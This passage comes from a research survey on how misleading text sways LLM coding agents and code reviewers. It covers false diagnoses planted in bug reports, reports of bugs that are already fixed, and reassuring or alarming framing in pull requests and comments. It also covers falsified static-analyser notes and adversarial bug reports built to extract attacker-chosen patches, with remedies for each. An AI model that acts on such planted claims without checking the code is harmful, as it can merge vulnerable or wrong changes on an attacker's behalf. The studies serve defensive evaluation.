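All of these depend on access to the rest of the repository. An agent that opens the tax module can look for calls from it to `split_invoice`, and it can run the example from the report to test the claim. A model in a fixed pipeline that supplies only the suggested code and asks for a patch can do neither. Agents also revise their own guesses when nobody has misled them. In 40 runs without guidance, they changed their first idea of the location 13 times. They may recover from a bad suggestion through the same process of checking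 a guess.

### From a tool's list to a reporter's claim

A wrong list of suspicious locations could be easier or harder for the agent to recover from than a false sentence in a bug report. The list was separate from the issue, so the agent still had an accurate complaint to compare it with. In the tax version, the false claim is part of the complaint and comes with a reason, which may make it more convincing. But a reporter usually blames one place, whereas a tool can return several wrong ones for the agent to rule out. The tools also tended to fail on harder bugs, since in all 18 combinations the unguided agent did worse on bugs the tool had missed than on those it had located correctly at the first attempt.

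The type of claim may also matter. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna true information derived from the developers' patches. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 73.4% to 76.2% when it was given the names of the functions to change, to 77.8% when it was given the cause without a location, and to 80.0% when it was given both. If agents make more use of a stated cause than of a location, a false cause could also lower their success rate more, but the experiment did not test false causes.

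Accurate reports can also point to the wrong place. *Inquest* (2026), which tests a localization agent on 26,544 real incidents, notes that the file named in an error trace is usually the one that detected the failure, not the one that caused it. The agent ranked a correct file first on 52.8% of the 12,799 reports that name no faulty file, compared with 83.3% of the rest. An agent that can't look beyond the first file it sees will therefore struggle with accurate reports too.

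### A wrong diagnosis inside the report

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) added false diagnoses to issues. They started from a real case in which a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that the function `f1_score` averaged over too many labels whenever the requested labels included column 0. According to Zhang and colleagues, the code ignored the requested labels whether or not they included column 0. The repair agent followed the user's diagnosis and added a special branch that ran only if label 0 was present.

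To create more such cases, the researchers chose tasks from SWE-bench Verified that at least three of five models had already solved. They gave o4-mini each correct patch and had it write two or three sentences blaming a plausible but wrong cause, which they appended to the issue. They then ran SWE-agent on the altered issue and stopped it once it had gathered enough information to act. Each tested model received the record up to that point and proposed the next step. O4-mini also scored the answers, giving 0 if the model accepted the false diagnosis, 1 if the response was mixed or uncertain, and 2 if the model resisted the diagnosis.

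Apart from DeepSeek's reasoning model, models accepted the diagnosis in between 20% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 49% (Qwen2.5-7B) of cases, with GPT-4o at 35%. DeepSeek's model accepted it in only 5%, but its evaluation was incomplete because some records were too long for it. A model could also fail to accept the diagnosis without clearly rejecting it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly resisted about 41% of the time and DeepSeek's model only about 9%, if the published average scores count a rating of 2 as 1 and a rating of 1 as one half, as their range suggests.

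An agent that starts on the wrong edit can still run the tests and undo it, so these rates aren't failure rates. The category also includes tasks from WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, and the published rates don't separate them from the coding tasks. The models date from 2024 and 2025. o4-mini's scores agreed with human scores in 76% of a sample of 160 cases from all categories.

One published example also raises doubts about the scoring. Django's `make_bytes` method turned a `memoryview`, a type of Python object, into text instead of reading its bytes. The false diagnosis blamed the method for not using a helper called `force_bytes`, which handles such objects correctly. The agent added a check that passes them to this helper. Zhang and colleagues call the result redundant and incorrect, but by their own description of the code, the patch seems likely to work if the file imports the helper.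 A judge that checks whether the agent repeated the false explanation can mark down a patch that fixes the bug.

### Reports of bugs that no longer exist

A true report also becomes false once somebody fixes the bug. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) uses this to test whether agents notice that there is nothing to do. The researchers applied the developers' fix before the agent started, then gave the agent the original report. For example, an agent given the old complaint about a missing cent and a repaired `split_invoice` should try to reproduce the bug, find that it is gone and submit nothing. All four models routinely submitted changes anyway.

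This is strong evidence that agents often act on the report even when the code contradicts it, but the measure counts any non-empty patch as a false action, including one that only adds a useful test. An agent may also submit a patch only because it was told to solve the issue. The remedy is also unclear. On ordinary tasks, a prompt about interpreting the issue before editing left Claude's resolution rate almost unchanged (65.2% before, 64.8% after) and raised GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. With a second prompt, which directed it to tests, GPT-5 resolved 44.0%.

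### Contradictory and ambiguous programming tasks

Drops are much larger in experiments where a model writes a short program from a description. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write three defective versions of each task in HumanEval and MBPP, a set of 974 simple Python problems. The incomplete version omits a necessary detail, the ambiguous one has more than one reasonable interpretation, and the contradictory one contains conflicting requirements. Five researchers reviewed all the rewritten tasks, judged that 85% were natural and 93% had the intended defect, and corrected the others by hand.

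The table averages the published success rates of the seven models.

| Description | HumanEval | Average drop | MBPP | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | | 42.1% | |
| Incomplete | 45.5% | 22 points | 24.3% | 18 points |
| Ambiguous | 40.4% | 27 points | 25.6% | 17 points |
| Contradictory | 6.6% | 61 points | 17.0% | 25 points |

The 61-point drop is weak evidence about reasoning, because programs are still graded with the original tests and fail if they follow the new instruction. In one contradictory task, the program must find the *n* smallest items in a dataset but return only one. In another, it must return the length of a string, and the declared return type is a string, while the original task expects a number. The declared return type has changed in four of the five contradictory HumanEval tasks that Larbi and colleagues print. This may explain why the drop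 is so much larger on HumanEval than on MBPP, whose tasks don't declare return types.

Some of the ambiguous versions are also unlike anything a user would write. One asks to swap uppercase and lowercase letters by saying that letters which "stand tall" should now "crouch".

*Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) made smaller changes and tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. It added LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems with detailed statements. The table gives the range of drops across the models in percentage points, with gains shown as negative numbers.

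| Change to the description | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | 7.9 to 15.3 | 5.1 to 10.8 | −1.2 to 4.0 |
| Vaguer words and names | 1.3 to 12.2 | 1.5 to 3.2 | −1.7 to 1.5 |
| Typos and broken formatting | −1.8 to 3.7 | −0.5 to 1.6 | −0.8 to 1.5 |

Removing a requirement hurts every model's performance on the two simpler benchmarks, while typos have little effect. Akli and colleagues attribute the small drops on LiveCodeBench to the sample inputs and outputs, which often still show the missing requirement. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of *n* different positive integers, no two of which add up to *k*. The altered version no longer says that the numbers must be different or positive. But its example gives 18 for *n* = 5 and *k* = 4, whereas five 1s would add up to only 5, so a model can infer that repeats aren't allowed.

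That result is one reason not to assume that repair agents would show the same large drops. A repository contains many such examples in its existing tests and in the code that calls a function, and an agent can run them. Small programming problems provide almost no information beyond the description, and the models in these experiments answered once without running their programs. Larbi and colleagues expect larger projects to be harder because they leave more room for defects in the description. Both could be true if agents resolve the contradictions that the repository can settle but fail on conflicts over what the user wants. For example, if a description requires three payers' shares to be equal and also to add up to 1,000 cents, searching the repository will not show which rule to drop.

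### Detecting a defective description first

A tool that noticed the conflict could ask about it before writing any code. Larbi and colleagues tested whether models notice such defects by showing them 300 original and 300 defective descriptions and asking which were clear. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. No model scored above 0.47, and several scored close to 0. Most models recognized contradictions more easily than omissions, and ambiguity was usually the hardest.

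Akli and colleagues trained SpecValidator, a small classifier with 1.5 billion parameters, to label a description as clean, vague, missing a requirement or badly formatted. It achieved an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.47 for GPT-5-mini and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4, both prompted without examples. F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of warnings that are correct. The comparison favours SpecValidator because its training and test defects came from the same procedure. Its most common error was confusing clean descriptions with incomplete ones, since nothing in the text shows that a requirement is missing.

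When Akli and colleagues applied SpecValidator to 456 original benchmark descriptions, it flagged 83. Three researchers checked the 33 flagged descriptions from MBPP and agreed that 24 lacked a necessary requirement. The classifier can therefore find some real defects, but its value on long bug reports is unknown.

A classifier that reads only the text also can't recognize the tax claim as false, because the sentence is clear, complete and compatible with the rest of the report, and only the code contradicts it. *IssueLighter* (2026) presents an agent that judges whether a report is valid before work begins. It cites a manual study of more than 600 invalid bug reports, which mostly resulted from testing errors, misunderstandings of what the software should do, and faults in external libraries. *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (2026)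 sorts such reports by cause so that a tool can offer a workaround or an explanation instead of a patch.

In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) gave a repair system 51 false bug reports written to cause harm. The system produced the patch the attacker wanted for 90% of them, and the best filter applied before repair blocked only 47%.

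## Experiments on the text that accompanies code under review

A repair agent given misleading guidance often recovers by running the program and tracing its calls. A code reviewer usually gets less feedback on its mistakes, and often no test will show that its verdict or comment was wrong. If it approves the faulty `split_invoice`, the project may merge the change, and nobody may notice the missing cent until a customer asks about it.

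A bug report describes a failure, but a pull request may name the author, explain the purpose of the change or list the results of earlier checks. Suppose the description of the faulty change reads "Split invoices between payers. All automated checks passed." The remark about the checks is weak evidence that the code is sound, but the code loses the cent with or without the remark. Experiments on framing keep the code fixed and change only remarks of this kind.

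### Six pairs of prompts

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) had eight models label 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, and the patched version of each, as safe or vulnerable. They wrote six pairs of prompts, with one reassuring and one alarming prompt in each pair, and a neutral prompt that only asked for a verdict.

The table gives the difference between the two versions in percentage points, averaged over the eight models. Detections are counted on the vulnerable functions and false alarms on the patched ones.

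| Subject of the text | Reassuring version | Alarming version | Extra detections | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's security background | Principal security engineer | Newly hired junior developer | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Author's record | Long-time contributor | First-time contributor | 15.2 | 14.1 |
| Stakes | Recognizing safe code prevents delays | Missing vulnerable code can cause a breach | 25.2 | 26.1 |
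| Task | Verify that the code follows security guidelines | Identify possible violations of the guidelines | 19.6 | 18.3 |
| Earlier verdict | Automated analysis marked it safe | Automated analysis marked it vulnerable | 14.6 | 14.0 |
| Earlier check | Passed the pre-merge checks | Did not pass them | 11.9 | 13.5 |

The results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. Each cell in the next table gives the extra detections, then the extra false alarms, for one pair of prompts. A minus sign means the model flagged less code with the alarming version.

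| Model | Author's security background | Stakes | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 12.6, 12.6 | 36.3, 30.6 | 9.2, 9.3 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 17.6, 18.4 | 35.0, 36.8 | 40.9, 44.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.9, 16.1 | 19.8, 23.1 | 25.4, 20.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 21.6, 23.5 | 25.5, 29.9 | 27.7, 24.4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 23.5, 25.1 | 29.7, 27.3 | −9.4, −13.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4, −5.8 | 21.5, 21.7 | −9.3, −10.9 |
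| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7, −1.6 | 13.6, 18.7 | 28.1, 32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8, 3.4 | 19.9, 20.6 | 4.3, 5.3 |

Text about the stakes or the task shifted every model's judgments in the expected direction. Text about the code author's background had little effect on the three commercial models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Mistral flagged less code when told that an earlier analysis had marked it vulnerable. When told that the code had failed the pre-merge checks, it flagged 21.6 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions, although the two statements give a reviewer much the same information.

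Compared with the neutral prompt, the reassuring statement about stakes lowered detections by 25 points on average, while the alarming one left them almost unchanged. For the task pair, most of the difference came from the alarming version, which asked for violations and raised detections by 16 points.

Changing the author's background had a small net effect on Claude, which flagged 12 vulnerable functions only for the junior developer and 15 only for the senior engineer. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects that cancel out. The differences could also be due to chance, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.2.

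Text about authors and earlier results had more effect on flaws that require reasoning, such as a possible division by zero, than on flaws with a recognizable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice. Text about authors changed detections by an average of 17.0 points for flaws that require reasoning and 8.6 points for the others. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that a model's verdicts are less certain for flaws that require reasoning, so a slight influence is enough to change them.

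The researchers repeated the experiment with 970 vulnerable Python functions and 1,242 vulnerable Java functions, and the effects were mostly in the same direction. Of the 144 differences in detection across the three languages, 133 were statistically significant. The Python and Java sets contain no sound code, so they provide no evidence about false alarms.

### Willingness to flag code

Across the 48 combinations of model and prompt pair on PrimeVul, Shahriar and colleagues fitted a line relating the change in false alarms to the change in detections. The slope was 0.994, so each extra point of detections came with about one extra point of false alarms. In signal detection terms, the accompanying text moves the threshold *c* and leaves the sensitivity *d′* roughly unchanged.

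But these models could hardly tell vulnerable functions from patched ones to begin with, so the framing could not have reduced that ability much. Half of the PrimeVul functions are vulnerable, so a detector that flags code at random has a precision of about 50%. The eight models had precisions of about 49% to 55%. Any text that makes such a model flag more vulnerable functions will also make it flag more patched ones. The result therefore doesn't show that a good detector would keep its accuracy under the same framing.

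A change in willingness to flag code isn't always a mistake, either. A human reviewer can reasonably demand less evidence after learning that an earlier analysis found a vulnerability, or tolerate more false alarms after hearing that missed vulnerabilities cause breaches. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a closer look at sound code should not find a flaw, and that models often invented one. In nine cases where the code really was vulnerable, GPT 5.2 changed its verdict from safe to vulnerable when the code was attributed to a senior engineer. It identified the actual flaw in only two of these cases and part of it in two more. This is good evidence that some of the new verdicts didn't come from a better reading of the code, even if becoming more suspicious was sensible.

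Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, found larger changes with whole files. They gave six models 247 vulnerable and 250 patched files, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that said the code was free of a particular type of vulnerability. In the table, *d′* is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged: neutral, "bug-free" | Patched files flagged: neutral, "bug-free" | *d′*: neutral, "bug-free" |
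|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2%, 3.6% | 96.8%, 2.0% | 0.06, 0.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4%, 8.5% | 68.4%, 5.2% | 0.00, 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8%, 53.8% | 95.2%, 49.2% | 0.19, 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4%, 75.5% | 95.7%, 54.9% | 0.23, 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5%, 79.4% | 92.8%, 66.4% | 0.23, 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7%, 88.8% | 88.0%, 71.2% | 0.54, 0.66 |

GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97% with the neutral prompt to 4% with the false reassurance, but with the neutral prompt it had also flagged 97% of the patched files. After the reassurance it flagged almost no files of either kind, so it could hardly tell them apart in either condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the correct verdict slightly more often after the reassurance, because its false alarms fell by more than its correct detections. None of the changes in *d′* is clearly larger than chance would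 produce.

The researchers also read the models' explanations under the neutral prompt and found that between 46% and 71% of the correct verdicts on vulnerable files cited a problem unrelated to the vulnerability. Some of the false alarms may be real defects, because a typical file has about 700 lines and the patch fixed only one flaw in it.

### Comments, names and unused code

Models that judge whether a short program is correct are a better test of the volume-knob account, because their judgments are accurate enough to be useful. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. They changed comments, variable names or unused code without altering what the program does.

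The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Python programs. The values of *d′* are again calculated from the published accuracies.

| Change | Correct programs judged correct | Incorrect programs judged correct | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 36.5% | 1.18 |
| Comment "correct code" | 88.1% | 48.2% | 1.23 |
| Comment that an expert wrote it | 81.3% | 39.8% | 1.15 |
| Comment that a beginner wrote it | 76.0% | 32.2% | 1.17 |
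| Comments that misdescribe the program | 68.8% | 23.5% | 1.21 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 84.3% | 48.2% | 1.05 |
| One unused function | 81.6% | 43.2% | 1.07 |
| Eight unused functions | 89.3% | 53.4% | 1.16 |

Sensitivity stays between 1.05 and 1.23, while the share of incorrect programs that the model accepts ranges from 24% to 53%. This supports the volume-knob account more strongly than the PrimeVul results do, because here the model could tell correct programs from incorrect ones to begin with and kept most of that ability.

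Random names made the model's judgements more favourable, which is odd because a person would probably find `zhVMfD` harder to follow than `total_sum` and trust the program less. Even two-letter random names had this effect, and longer ones had a larger effect. Moon and colleagues suggest that the model wrongly treats long names as a sign of sophistication. Unused functions also make the program longer, so their effect may come from a general bias towards long answers.

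Larger models were not consistently more robust. GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of the correct Java programs in their original form but only 59.8% when comments misdescribed them. All the judges in the study are from 2025 or earlier, and the programs are far shorter than most pull requests.

### False assurances and false alarms from a static analyser

A static analyser examines code without running it, and many review tools pass its findings to a language model. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether models check such findings. The researchers built an analyser that lists the risky operations in a C or C++ function, the checks that protect each one, and any missing checks. They then falsified some of the analyser's output.

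`split_invoice` has a suitable operation, the division by `n`, which fails if there are no payers. A true note would say that nothing checks `n` before the division. A false assurance would cite a line that supposedly performs this check. If a developer then added the check, a false alarm would say it was still missing. A model can refute either false note by reading the function.

The study compares each false note with true notes about the same operations, so that the presence of a note isn't what makes the difference. It measures how far false notes move verdicts towards their own claim:

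$$\Delta_{\text{assurance}} = P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{true notes})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{alarm}} = P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{true notes})$$

$$A = \Delta_{\text{assurance}} - \Delta_{\text{alarm}}$$

The first shift is for vulnerable functions and the second for patched ones. If false notes only changed a model's willingness to flag code, both kinds of note should have about the same effect, and the asymmetry *A* would be close to zero. The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from four model configurations, then fixed their hypothesis and tested it on seven new models. The average asymmetry was 0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable".

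With DeepSeek's chat model, false assurances lowered the detection of vulnerable functions from 75% to 64%. False alarms raised its accuracy on patched functions from 67% to 79%. When warned that a check was missing, the model tended to look for it, find it and judge the function safe. By a conservative count, it disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. False assurances also lowered detection by 19 percentage points each for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, two of the new models, so the problem isn't confined to old or weak models.

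The model may find it harder to establish that a check is absent than to find one that exists. To test this, the researchers asked the DeepSeek model to verify each claim separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so in most cases it could have identified a false assurance if it had checked. Failure to check is only a partial explanation, though, because a function often had several false notes, and the model refuted all of them in 36 of 57 vulnerable functions, compared with 48 of the 57 patched counterparts.

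Part of the 11-point drop may also arise because the false assurance replaces a true note, which often points to the flaw in a vulnerable function. True notes had raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate by about 6 points compared with no notes, although that gain was not significant.

These results qualify the volume-knob account but do not refute it. The model can use the function to verify a statement that line 12 checks `n`, but not a statement that a senior engineer wrote the code. Whether the model verifies a checkable statement seems to depend on whether the statement suggests that the code is correct or faulty.

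### A benchmark with no significant effect

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, wrote 100 vulnerable samples in Python, JavaScript and Java and gave each one several sets of comments, including accurate ones, neutral ones and false claims that the code was safe. Across eight models, the false claims changed detection rates by between −5% and +4%, and none of the changes was significant (*p* > 0.21). When the code had no comments, the five commercial models found 89% to 96% of the flaws, and the three open models found 53% to 72%.

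Sample size explains some of the disagreement. With 100 samples, a 5-point drop cannot be significant, because even a loss of five detections with no gains gives *p* = 0.06 in the exact McNemar test. If a model lost eight detections and gained three, the 95% interval would run from about a 1-point gain to an 11-point drop. The benchmark could easily have missed effects of that size, and *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) notes that Thornton also records 28 individual misses that the comments caused. But 100 samples would be enough to reveal drops of 20 points or more.

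The choice of models doesn't explain the absence of such drops, because LLaMA 3.3, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested in both Thornton's study and that of Shahriar and colleagues. The share of vulnerable functions that LLaMA 3.3 flagged was 41 percentage points lower when an earlier analysis had marked them safe than when it had marked them vulnerable, but false claims in comments had no significant effect on the model.

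The type of text is a more likely explanation. The largest and most consistent effects in the PrimeVul experiment came from text about the stakes and the task, and Thornton's comments included no such text. Location may also matter, because Shahriar and colleagues put their statements in the request, where a model might treat them as coming from the user, while Thornton put his in the code. But location can't be the whole explanation, because the comments in Moon and colleagues' experiment were also in the code and had a clear effect.

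The difficulty of the code probably matters as well. Thornton confirmed that static analysers can detect every flaw he used, so most of them may have recognizable patterns. In the PrimeVul experiment, detection of patterned flaws was also less sensitive to text about authors or earlier results. Accompanying text is less likely to change a verdict when the model is confident in it. Running the same models on the PrimeVul functions with Thornton's comments added would help to separate the two explanations.

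### Developers with and without a security instruction

People also find different faults depending on what they are told to look for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review a 160-line Java change with two planted security flaws. The code wrote users' personal data to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method.

| Instruction | Developers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
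|---|---|---|---|
| Review the change | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security problems, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security problems, with a checklist for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The last figure in the table is 28 out of 41, or 68%. Braz and colleagues print 61%, which doesn't match their counts. Checklists added no significant benefit in either case.

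Across both types of flaw, developers found 12% of the flaws without the instruction and 54% with the instruction alone, a detection rate between four and five times as high. Braz and colleagues conclude that the instruction makes detection eight times as likely, but eight is an odds ratio.

The closest comparison with the models is the prompt that asked for violations of security guidelines, which raised detections by 16 points. The comparison is loose because the models were told to act as security reviewers in every condition, whereas the 33 developers in the first row had no reason to focus on security. Several said they had been thinking about readability or structure.

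The developers had to identify the particular flaw, so their improvement can't come from calling more code vulnerable. A model, by contrast, can get credit for a correct verdict even if it invents the reason. But Braz and colleagues used only one code change, which contained both flaws, so the detection rates don't show how often the instruction would lead people to object to sound code.

### No neutral paraphrase of a pull request

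None of these experiments strictly tests rewording, because the texts they compare differ in meaning, such as a statement about a junior developer and one about a senior engineer, or a true note and a false one. A direct test would paraphrase the descriptions or linked issues of real pull requests without changing their content, then compare the resulting reviews. No such experiment seems to have appeared, though a small one could easily escape notice. Studies that change pull-request text have focused on deliberate manipulation.

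The experiment would not be hard to design. For the billing program, the two descriptions might be "Divide the invoice total equally among the payers" and "Each payer gets an equal part of the invoice total". Researchers would run the reviewer several times on each description, both with the faulty code and with a repaired version. The repaired version would help them distinguish the reviewer's ability to detect the fault from its general willingness to comment, and the repeated runs would show how much its output varies by chance.

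*Trusting the Tool* provides the nearest available evidence. One condition kept the content of every assurance but presented it as a claim to verify instead of a fact. Under false assurances, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 64% to 82%. On new functions it rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not significant (*p* = 0.30). The new wording also implied that the assurances might be wrong, so it was not a pure paraphrase.

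### Checking the code separately

Because that replication failed, the researchers developed further remedies on one set of functions and tested the best one on another. The table shows their results for the DeepSeek model. Accuracy under false assurances is the model's detection rate, because only vulnerable functions had such notes.

| Remedy | Function pairs | Under false assurances | With true notes |
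|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all assurances | 187 | No effect | Detection fell by 10 points |
| Judge the code first, then read the notes and reconsider | 237 | Rose by 5 points | Accuracy rose by 5 points |
| Check every claim in a separate request and hide the refuted ones | 237 | Rose by 6 points | |
| Check every claim in a separate request and list the refuted ones | 237 | 59% to 72% | No significant loss |
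| Check and list refuted claims, final test | 300 | 54% to 66% | No change |

Only some of the functions in each set had suitable notes. Judging the code before reading the notes, to prevent an early impression, did little against false assurances. It did more to help the model benefit from true notes, which otherwise hardly improved accuracy. Checking claims separately worked better, with a significant gain of 12 points in the final test (*p* = 0.002). With a second model, Qwen-plus, detection rose only from 78% to 84%, and it fell by 5 points with true notes. Either change could be chance. The method doubles the number of requests.

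People can deliberately exploit review tools' reliance on accompanying text, but Alexopoulos and colleagues found that removing the pull-request text restored detection in every affected case. Removing text can hinder ordinary reviews, however. Thornton found that weaker models detected fewer flaws when he removed the comments, presumably because some comments were helpful. A reviewer without the description also can't know that the first payer should get the extra cent. A project could instead have the tool look for faults in the code alone, then use the description to check separately whether the change does what it should.

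Thornton achieved the best detection rate, 96.9%, by adding a static analyser's findings to the prompt as points to verify. This caught 47% of the flaws that the models had missed. That figure is probably optimistic for real projects, because he had selected flaws that static analysers can detect. The findings were also warnings rather than assurances, and models tend to check warnings.

Merely prompting a model to write tests is less promising. When Moon and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging a program, the average shift caused by comments, names and unused code fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points on correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 on incorrect ones. But average accuracy on the unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

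The wording of the task prompt is the easiest influence to control because the team that runs the reviewer writes it. Using the same prompt for every pull request would at least keep the threshold for reporting a problem from shifting between reviews. The team could choose that prompt by measuring detections and false alarms on its own code.
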